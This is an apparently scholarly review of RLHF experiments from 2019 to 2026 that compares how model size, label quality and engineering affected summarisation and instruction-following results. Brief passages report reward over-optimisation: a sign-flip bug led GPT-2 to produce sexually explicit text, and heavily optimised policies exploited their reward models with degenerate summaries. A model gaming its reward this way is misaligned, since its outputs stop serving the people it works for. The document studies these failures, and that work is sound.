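Size alone is a poor explanation for the failed summaries, because the same 774-million-parameter model had learned a style from a twelfth as many comparisons. The team also discovered by accident that the model could follow a reward closely. A programming mistake reversed the signs of the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward favoured it, and by morning the model was writing only fluent but sexually explicit text.

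A larger model would also have been trained on the same labellers' preferences. They preferred copied sentences to human summaries about nine times in ten or more, so a model that wrote as well as people would have earned more reward by copying. GPT-2 could be trained to copy less. When it first had supervised fine-tuning on reference summaries, the same 60,000-comparison procedure produced a model that copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on news.

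However, that GPT-2 model was accurate on only 11 of 30 Reddit posts, so better labels might not have been enough. Labellers who penalised both copying and mistakes would have found few of its summaries to reward. The experiment cannot show whether a model of its size could have learned to paraphrase accurately from good comparisons, because the model was not trained on any.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this by training a 770-million-parameter summariser on the 64,000 TL;DR comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020 with better quality control. On 100 posts, raters picked the model's summary as the best of four 73% of the time and the human reference 13% of the time. It beat OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF summariser 66% of the time, but its summaries were slightly longer, and the two were about equal after adjusting for length. A policy the size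 of the 2019 one can therefore produce summaries that people prefer to human-written ones.

Zhao and colleagues changed more than the labels from the 2019 experiment, though. They started with T5, a pretrained model of a different design. After supervised fine-tuning, it already matched OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model at the same stage, so it was a much stronger starting point than its size suggests. They also replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that makes the preferred summary in each pair more likely than the other. The network they used to rank summaries during training had 11 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the summariser. Smaller ranking networks did not train reliably in their setup, so a model of GPT-2's size may have been large enough to write good summaries but too small to learn from comparisons which ones were good.

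## Summarisation and instruction following with GPT-3 models, 2020 to 2022

The 2019 experiments did not settle whether GPT-2 summarised poorly because it was too small or because it had learned from poor labels. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, less than twice as many as the 2019 model had. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used much the same procedure to teach GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Both teams changed much besides model size.

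### Summarising Reddit posts

The 2020 team again used TL;DR posts from Reddit. They kept 123,169 posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would affect the comparisons less. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style base models on the reference summaries. Each fine-tuned model then became the starting point for both a policy and a reward model of the same size, so the 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained with a reward model no larger than itself. Few of the roughly 65,000 comparisons included summaries by larger models. Only about 7% included one by a model with 6.7 billion parameters, while about 17% included one by a model with 750 million.

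The labelling was much more careful than in 2019. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. Under their instructions, capturing the essence of the post mattered most, followed by clarity and accuracy. According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. The researchers also did some of the comparisons themselves, held video calls to discuss disagreements and fired the weakest labellers.

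The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback had a 61% win rate, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback won about 70% of the time. The larger supervised model had 13 billion parameters according to the paper and 12 billion according to the blog post.

Part of this gain came from longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer, so the models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate from 70% to 65%. At that size, length explained about a third of the advantage of training on feedback over supervised fine-tuning.

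Reddit users wrote the reference summaries for their own posts, so a model could beat them without summarising as well as a skilled person. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 23% of the references, 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 45% of those from the model of the same size trained with feedback.

The models did not go back to copying. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appeared in the post. Feedback raised this figure from 49% to 53% for the smaller model and lowered it from 49% to 46% for the larger one. The larger model may have been better at paraphrasing, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

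The team did not test the feedback models against supervised models fine-tuned on summaries written by labellers, which would have been an important comparison. Labellers spent thousands of hours judging summaries, and the team could not afford to have them spend as long writing good ones. The supervised models therefore learned from Reddit users' own summaries, while the feedback models also learned from the judgements of carefully trained labellers. Some of the feedback models' advantage may have come from better data rather than from the use of comparisons.

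### Transfer to news articles

The team then had the Reddit-trained models summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models' pretraining data included news, but the comparisons and reinforcement learning used none. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7.

| Source of summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised on Reddit | 138 | 4.26 |
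| 6.7 billion, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 1.3 billion, feedback on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7 billion, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7 billion, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (11 billion), supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Feedback on Reddit posts improved the news summaries by 0.60 points for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger one. The larger model came close to a model of the same size trained on news. OpenAI says that it beats the human references after adjusting for length. That adjustment is uncertain because the references were almost twice as long, and the two ranges of length barely overlapped.

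Copying a news article's first three sentences still beat everything else, as it had in 2019. This time the researchers checked 143 cases and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 20 of those cases, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least 3 points above the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were probably highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. So the 2019 labellers' preference for copied news sentences was more reasonable than it had seemed.

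### How far the reward model could be trusted

Stiennon and colleagues also measured over-optimisation. They trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked higher-scoring summaries less than lower-scoring ones. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a man hoping to take up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

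The policies the team finally used stayed much closer to their starting models. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18, against 250 for the most extreme policy. Over a summary of about 45 tokens, a divergence of 18 means the trained policy typically gave each token it wrote about one and a half times the probability that the starting model did.

The team also tried sampling many summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, which involves no further training of the policy. When this method and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be about equally good. Picking the best of many samples can only improve results by selecting summaries that the supervised model could already write. This supports the pretrained-prior explanation, although supervised fine-tuning had also shaped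 that model.

The researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see what made a reward model accurate. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from the 774 million parameters used in 2019 to 6.7 billion would add 5 to 6 points. Getting the same gain from data would take about thirty times as many comparisons, if the trend continued that far.

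These gains are steady over a range that begins well below the size of the 2019 model, which favours the gradual explanation over a threshold. But they are gains in how well a model predicts people's choices, and a small increase in that accuracy might make a large difference to the policy trained with the model.

The reward models could detect some of the failures seen in 2019. GPT-2, for example, had often swapped people's names when it paraphrased. When the team reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 97% of the time.

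The smaller reward model also learned a shortcut that the larger one mostly avoided. Most posts in the dataset ask for advice, but one of the forums is for embarrassing stories. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of those stories, the smaller model correctly preferred the original summary only 34% of the time, against 75% for the larger one. The larger model was worse at penalising repetition. It preferred a post's title alone to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller one.

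### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever a user asked, not just summarise. They trained it in three stages and called it InstructGPT.

| Stage | Training prompts | Main source of prompts | What labellers provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Labellers | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Customers | A ranking of four to nine responses |
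| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

Before the team discarded ties, the rankings contained about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, so InstructGPT's reward model had several times as many comparisons as the 2020 summarisation models. The customers were people trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Open-ended writing made up 46% of the prompts for the reward model, and summarising only 4%.

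The team hired about 40 contractors after testing them on, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers'. It trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable to train and took much more compute to use. In early tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies.

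Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the prompt that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. The prompt helped, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prompt.

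Labellers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had supplied it. The models had therefore learned more than the tastes of the people who trained them, although both groups were hired through the same companies. The result also barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so it was not just an effect of testing on prompts written for InstructGPT.

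Feedback also improved on supervised fine-tuning. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on example responses. As with the summarisers, the model trained with feedback also had more data. InstructGPT used the supervised model's roughly 13,000 prompts plus rankings for about 33,000 more.

The choice of prompts made a large difference. The team also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, FLAN and T0. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons, and the T0 model 27%, against a model of the same size trained on about 13,000 example responses from the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections favour tasks a computer can mark automatically, such as classifying text and answering questions,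 which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### The alignment tax and its repair

Training on feedback made the models worse on several standard tests. The table gives the change in score relative to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size, first with ordinary RLHF and then with pretraining updates mixed into the reinforcement learning. The prompts included worked examples. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a description.

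| Test | 1.3 billion: RLHF | With mixing | 6 billion: RLHF | With mixing | 175 billion: RLHF | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −10.8 | −0.5 | −10.0 | +1.5 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −0.7 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −3.7 | −5.5 | −1.9 | −13.4 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | +0.9 | −0.6 | +1.7 | −3.2 | +2.9 |

Without mixing, the largest model's scores fell the most on all four tests. Mixing removed most of the drop at every size and turned it into a small gain on HellaSwag, with little effect on labellers' preferences. Anthropic later measured the alignment tax at more model sizes, which the next section covers.

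Mixing in pretraining data helped less when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP without examples, ordinary RLHF lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2.

The team also tried to preserve the old abilities by raising the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual strength. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't fully recover, so some pretraining text seems to have been necessary.

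### Code and other languages

InstructGPT also showed evidence of transfer to kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. More than 96% of the data was in English, and very little of it involved code, yet the largest InstructGPT model could summarise code, answer questions about it and follow instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French, whereas GPT-3 responded with more story requests.

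Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages or answer questions about code. They chose prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select the best responses. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in another language, and in the paper's example, its explanation of a piece of code isn't quite right. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if a user worded the prompt carefully, and it answered the same code question about half the time.

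This fits the instruction-comprehension explanation, since the model could do kinds of tasks that people hadn't demonstrated or ranked. It also fits the pretrained-prior explanation, because GPT-3 already had the necessary knowledge of French and code. The habit of carrying out requests transferred to those tasks.

### What changed besides size

The table compares Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers with the models of 2020 and 2022.

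| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Reward model parameters | 774 million | Same as the policy | 6 billion |
| Pretraining text | 40 gigabytes of web pages | 200–300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | GPT-3's broad mix of internet text |
| Policy's starting point | Base model in the main runs | Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | Supervised fine-tuning on labellers' responses, with some pretraining text mixed in |
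| Human judgments | 60,000 choices among four | About 65,000 choices between two | Rankings of four to nine responses to 33,000 prompts |
| When people judged | During reinforcement learning | In large batches between training runs | Between training runs |
| Labellers | Scale AI managed them | About 80, whom the researchers trained and monitored | About 40, who passed a screening test |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate |

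The 2020 models were pretrained on far more text than GPT-2, even those of a similar size. GPT-2's training set was 40 gigabytes, which is very roughly 10 billion tokens.

### How much better labels and engineering explain

Some evidence that the labels changed comes from summaries that no trained model wrote. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple extracts like this did poorly with their labellers. The new labellers still preferred copying on news articles, which the researchers thought was reasonable, so they weren't simply hostile to copying. Length may have contributed to the difference, because the 2020 team had removed posts with very short references, which would have made the remaining references look better.

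Agreement between labellers and researchers also improved, but the raw figures are misleading because random choices would agree 25% of the time on the four-way choices of 2019 and 50% on the two-way choices of 2020. A rough correction is to express each figure's improvement over chance as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

| Who was compared, on Reddit summaries | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
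|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% or 46% | 17% or 28% | 77% | 54% |

There are two figures for 2019 because that paper's text and table are inconsistent. The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, so the task had probably not become much easier to judge. The labellers agreed with the researchers much less in 2019, but by 2020 they did so as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The 77% comes from comparisons of one model's summaries. Over the whole training set, the estimate is 73%, or 46% after correction, which still matches the agreement among researchers.

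When Stiennon and colleagues cleaned the labels further by leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, the reward model did not improve. Leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. This fits the earlier evidence that random mistakes do little harm. The better labelling procedure probably helped mainly by giving labellers the right idea of a good summary, so that they no longer relied on the same shortcut.

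Several technical changes also helped. In a direct comparison, using a separate value network led to higher reward than using a shared one. For the final tests, the team had every model choose the most probable next token at each step, which worked better than the partly random sampling the 2019 team had used.

However, the 2020 models were already good before they received any feedback, which better labels can't explain. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the 6.7-billion-parameter model received nearly as many perfect scores from labellers as the human reference summaries did. GPT-2 had summarised only 8 of 30 Reddit posts accurately after supervised fine-tuning. The larger model, the extra pretraining text and the cleaner reference summaries could each have contributed to this improvement.

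Running the 2020 procedure on a model of GPT-2's size would have been the obvious way to separate these causes. The team had a 750-million-parameter supervised model and collected more than 10,000 comparisons involving its summaries, but every reinforcement learning policy they list has at least 1.3 billion parameters. There is therefore good evidence that labels and engineering were part of the answer, but these experiments did not test whether they were enough.

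### Whether the method needed GPT-3's full size

Learning from human feedback worked for summarising with models much smaller than the full GPT-3. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters, less than 1% of the full GPT-3's count, passed the baseline test on Reddit posts using a reward model of the same size. Any threshold for this task was therefore at or below 1.3 billion parameters. It could in principle lie between 774 million and 1.3 billion, but reward models improved steadily across that range, with no sign of a threshold. Size still helped, since the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser was clearly better.

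The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT provides similar but weaker evidence for instruction following. It learned from a reward model more than four times its size. Labellers ranked responses from several InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many came from the largest. If many did, the small model's training depended partly on a large model that could already produce good responses for labellers to choose. Many prompts also came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models, and people might not have sent such varied requests to a weak model.

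The small model's win over GPT-3 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an untuned model often doesn't attempt the task, and a much less knowledgeable model can beat it by attempting it. Users benefit from this, but the test prompts came from the same sort of customers as the training prompts, so the win doesn't show that the small model could follow unfamiliar kinds of instruction. The examples with code and French came only from the 175-billion-parameter model. On a test of truthfulness, human judges found that InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 at the two larger sizes, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The small model did improve when the team trained it without the pretraining updates, so size alone didn't cause the failure.

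## Experiments that repeat the same training at many model sizes

OpenAI trained its summarisers at two sizes and InstructGPT at three, which is too few to tell a threshold from a steady improvement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. The smallest was a sixtieth of the size of the 2019 summariser, and the largest was nearly seventy times its size.

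### Anthropic's seven assistants

Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked, such as answering questions or editing documents. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the researchers treated as the worse one. Most experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

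Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data. Anthropic supervised its labellers less closely than OpenAI had. Its researchers decided which labellers to keep based on how well they wrote to the model, didn't check which responses they preferred, and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. On a sample of about 320 pairs, researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. Corrected for chance as in the previous section, their agreement was 26%, about half the figure for OpenAI's labellers in 2020.

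The training worked anyway, so close agreement between labellers and researchers can't have been essential. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was harder than usual, and people may find chat responses harder to rank than summaries. But their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. That would happen if much of the disagreement was random, rather than the result of a shared shortcut like the one labellers used in 2019.

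The policies started from models that had gone through context distillation, not from examples that labellers had written. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always present. The researchers gave the 52-billion-parameter base model a prompt containing conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by other text, and recorded its predictions for each next token. They then trained models of every size to make the same predictions without the prompt.

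Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses, and their choices determined each model's Elo rating. A 174-point lead means a 73% win rate anywhere on the scale. Feedback raised the ratings of small and large models by about the same amount, as the rating curves for the starting and trained models were roughly parallel. It also improved the assistants far more than making them larger did. When trained models are compared with their starting models, these experiments show no size below which training on comparisons failed to help.

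Two features of the design make this result harder to interpret. Almost all the comparisons were between outputs of 52-billion-parameter models, which should have put small policies at a disadvantage because their text looked unlike the text the reward model was trained to score. Models more than fifty times smaller, with about a billion parameters, still improved, so models of about GPT-2's size could learn from this feedback. However, context distillation had already trained the small policies to imitate a much larger model, an advantage GPT-2 never had.

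Small models were also harder to train, and the researchers had to cut some of their runs short because they became unstable. In a related experiment with models that wrote code, the researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter size because they could not train it stably. They trained the larger models for longer because those runs were more robust, so the comparison between sizes is not perfectly even. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

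### What a larger reward model adds

For the helpfulness comparisons, the researchers found that a simple formula roughly predicted a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the higher score to the response that the crowdworker chose:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · ln(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · ln(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Doubling the model's size adds about half a percentage point, and doubling the data adds about one point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 66% for the smallest model, 69% for one of GPT-2's size and 72% for the largest. OpenAI's summarisation reward models had gained about the same amount from doubling the data, but they had gained more than three times as much from doubling the size as these models do.

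The formula describes a slope with no threshold. But when Bai and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, the learning curves changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million parameters and a few billion, a range that includes both the 2019 summariser and the smaller one from 2020. They suggest that this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had generated the data. OpenAI had found steady gains on its own summarisation data over the same range, so the sharp change may instead depend on how Anthropic trained its reward models, which included an extra stage of training on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

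Small reward models had more trouble than large ones learning two goals at once. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since refusing to answer is harmless but unhelpful. When harmlessness had ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% for the largest.

The team also tested how easily a policy could exploit its reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one and used the other as a check. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training score kept rising above the check, a sign of over-optimisation. Larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model. Some of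 the trouble with small models therefore comes from the reward model rather than the policy.

Collecting new comparisons as the models improved helped with over-optimisation, as it had for the Atari agents. For about five weeks, the team retrained the reward models and policies roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare the newest models' responses. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from improved models.

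### How far the policy had to move

During much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so doubling the gain meant quadrupling the divergence. The KL penalty contributed little to this relationship, because Anthropic set its strength to 0.001. A divergence of 100, more than most runs reached, would have lowered the reward by only 0.1 points.

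Bai and colleagues give a short derivation of why reward grows as the square root of the divergence when the policy has changed only slightly. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount δ. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so it grows in proportion to δ². The reward is not at a maximum when training starts, because nobody has optimised the starting model for it, so it grows in proportion to δ, and therefore to the square root of the divergence.

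This relation holds only while the policy is still close to where it began. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest that training in this range concentrates the policy on behaviour it already had, and that learning new skills would break the relation. They also note a similar relation in OpenAI's results from sampling many summaries and keeping the best one. This supports the pretrained-prior explanation, although the derivation would apply to any small change, including one that taught the model a little.

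When the same reward models were used to train and evaluate the policies, the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, so a given change in the policy raised the reward by about the same amount in a small model as in a large one. The large model finished higher mainly because it started higher. If this holds generally, researchers could predict how a large model will respond to feedback by training a small one, though the smallest models are a poor guide because they are unstable.

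### When the alignment tax became a bonus

Size mattered more for the models' other abilities. Bai and colleagues ran seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion on models with and without the feedback training. When the prompt contained no worked examples, feedback training lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The two largest improved on every test except TriviaQA, the trivia test. When the prompt contained examples, they scored about the same with or without feedback training. Bai and colleagues put the change from lower to higher scores at about 10 billion parameters, though they had no model between 3 billion and 13 billion.

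Feedback helped the large models only when they had to work out the task without examples, which fits the instruction-comprehension explanation. The results of an experiment with code fit it too. The team fine-tuned models on Python code and then gave them the usual feedback training on conversations, which included almost no code. This training made the small models worse at writing programs and the large ones better. But a prompt with a few sample conversations improved the code model without feedback training slightly more than feedback did. Feedback probably made large models better at using skills they already had, much as a good prompt does.

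InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter version lost more performance than the smaller ones until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that training on human feedback hurt small models and helped large ones. The two teams used different tests, which may explain the conflict. InstructGPT's largest losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, neither of which Anthropic tested.

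In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 3 billion parameters by repeatedly sampling several responses to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning the model on it. Translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse as the reward rose, while scores for common sense rose at first and then fell. So the first two skills seem vulnerable at both 3 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a model's size does not by itself determine whether such training weakens its existing skills.

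The alignment tax also depends on how researchers train the model. Lin and colleagues found that averaging the model's parameters from before and after feedback training recovered much of the loss. This worked better than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping early and penalising changes to the parameters, and it beat retraining on pretraining text in two out of three comparisons. But every method gave up some reward, so none removed the conflict between increasing reward and preserving the model's earlier abilities.

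### Repeating the summarisation work on open models

For several years, researchers outside the large companies struggled to reproduce OpenAI's results. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 Reddit summariser using the freely available Pythia base models. They used OpenAI's posts and comparisons to train models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each size four times with different random seeds, which shows how much the results varied by chance.

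The team used GPT-3.5 to compare the models' summaries with human-written references. Win rates rose with model size, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter summariser. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than those with only supervised fine-tuning, but they still won when the team compared summaries of similar length.

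The table shows the reward models' average accuracy in predicting the choices of OpenAI's labellers, and how often the models agreed with GPT-3.5. The reward models' training data included no comparisons of news summaries.

| Reward model | Labellers' choices, Reddit | Labellers' choices, news | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
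| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy on the labellers' choices rises smoothly, by about 2 points for each doubling in size, which is close to what OpenAI had found. Agreement with GPT-3.5 seems to jump, from worse than chance at 1 billion parameters to 73% at 2.8 billion. The below-chance figure is odd, since the same reward model predicted people's choices fairly well. It also makes the win rates of the smallest summarisers hard to interpret, because the judge's choices often differed from those of the reward model used to train them.

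Two of the four runs with 1 billion parameters failed. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text consisted of sentences with the spaces removed. These policies had earned high rewards, so the failures were due to over-optimisation. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, compared with 18 for OpenAI's policy of similar size. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all model sizes and stages of training, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. A learning rate better suited to the small model might have prevented the failures.

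The paper lists 25 details of the implementation, many of which are easy to get wrong. For example, programmers often pad short texts to a standard length with the same token that marks the end of a summary. The training code ignores padding, so it ignores the real endings too, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end token, so Huang and colleagues gave any summary without one a fixed reward of −1.

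The team also turned off dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO relies on the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old versions of a policy give to the same text, and dropout changes those probabilities randomly even when the policy has not changed. The team started the value network from the reward model, which gives better updates early in training.

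Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch, but did not measure how much most of these details contributed. Whitening lowered the win rate only because it made the summaries shorter. Their work is good evidence that the method needs careful programming. It doesn't show that poor programming explains the 2019 results, since some of the details come from OpenAI's 2019 code.

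Huang and colleagues also looked at which words the training had changed. At each point in a trained model's summary, they checked whether the base model would have ranked the same token first, and most of the time it would have. The differences were mainly at the beginning and end of the summary. They conclude that the ability to summarise arguably comes mostly from pretraining. That is reasonable, but at each point they gave the base model everything the trained model had written so far, and a few different words at the start can decide what the rest of a summary is about.

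### Gains that shrink in large models

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI found that larger policies gained less from feedback. They trained policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters using the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. On tests of mathematics, programming and science questions, the average gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. Gains also shrank with policy size when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

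This result is compatible with Anthropic's parallel lines because the two teams measured different things. Anthropic asked people which response they preferred, while Hou and colleagues counted correct answers and trained the reward model partly on labels that marked answers as right or wrong. A larger model gets more questions right before it receives feedback, so feedback has less to improve. Hou and colleagues also used only policies well above the sizes at which other teams had seen training fail, so their experiment can't show whether training stops working below some smaller size.

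Hou and colleagues also collected more than 200,000 prompts to see whether longer training would help. Test scores rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing. A larger reward model helped somewhat. With four responses per prompt, the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests rose from 50.7 before feedback to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. But on a test of general preferences in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy, perhaps because the larger one had fitted mistakes in the labels.

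*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar limit on prompts. Raising the share of newly collected prompts in training from 10% to 20% or 50% made the results noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. It also reports that a larger model improved when a small model selected its prompts, so small models can be useful guides to large ones for some purposes, despite Anthropic's warning.

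### Models below 500 million parameters

The smallest models have received less attention, partly because many researchers assume that PPO is too unstable for them. Haque, Islam and Karray (July 2026) investigated this instability in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They trained five base models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters, on each of three kinds of text, for a total of fifteen runs.

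The team traced the instability to three problems. A widely used software library sometimes froze, without warning, the parameters it was supposed to train, so the policy generated text and the program computed a loss, but the parameters never changed. In models below 200 million parameters, storing numbers at low precision could produce probability ratios above a million, which crashed the training. Extreme rewards could also push the policy into writing nonsense. The team fixed these problems by rebuilding the trainable part of the network before PPO, storing numbers at higher precision, limiting the rewards, skipping unstable updates and restoring an earlier copy of the policy after a failure. With all these fixes, every run finished.

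The table gives each run's perplexity and estimated win rate. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The win rate estimates how often the model's outputs after reinforcement learning beat those of the same model before it.

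| Model | Simple stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 51.4; 48.6% | 70.3; 45.7% | 115.1; 48.6% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 7.0; 53.0% | 18.8; 47.1% | 24.4; 50.3% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 13.5; 52.8% | 29.4; 45.6% | 53.5; 50.5% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 5.3; 59.7% | 12.7; 50.0% | 16.7; 56.5% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 6.5; 59.9% | 16.2; 45.9% | 25.4; 39.9% |

Only three of the fifteen gains were statistically significant: those of the two largest models on stories and the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on Wikipedia. The largest Pythia model became significantly worse on Wikipedia. Haque and colleagues propose that success depends on whether the starting model has a perplexity below 20 and the reward model distinguishes good text from bad, regardless of the number of parameters.

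The Wikipedia results give the pretrained-prior explanation some support. SmolLM2 improved while a slightly larger Pythia model got worse, and SmolLM2 had predicted the text better beforehand. But perplexity also depends on how predictable the text is, and simple stories are easy to predict. None of the five models improved on news, even the three with perplexities below 20. The rule may partly reflect which kind of text suited the reward model.

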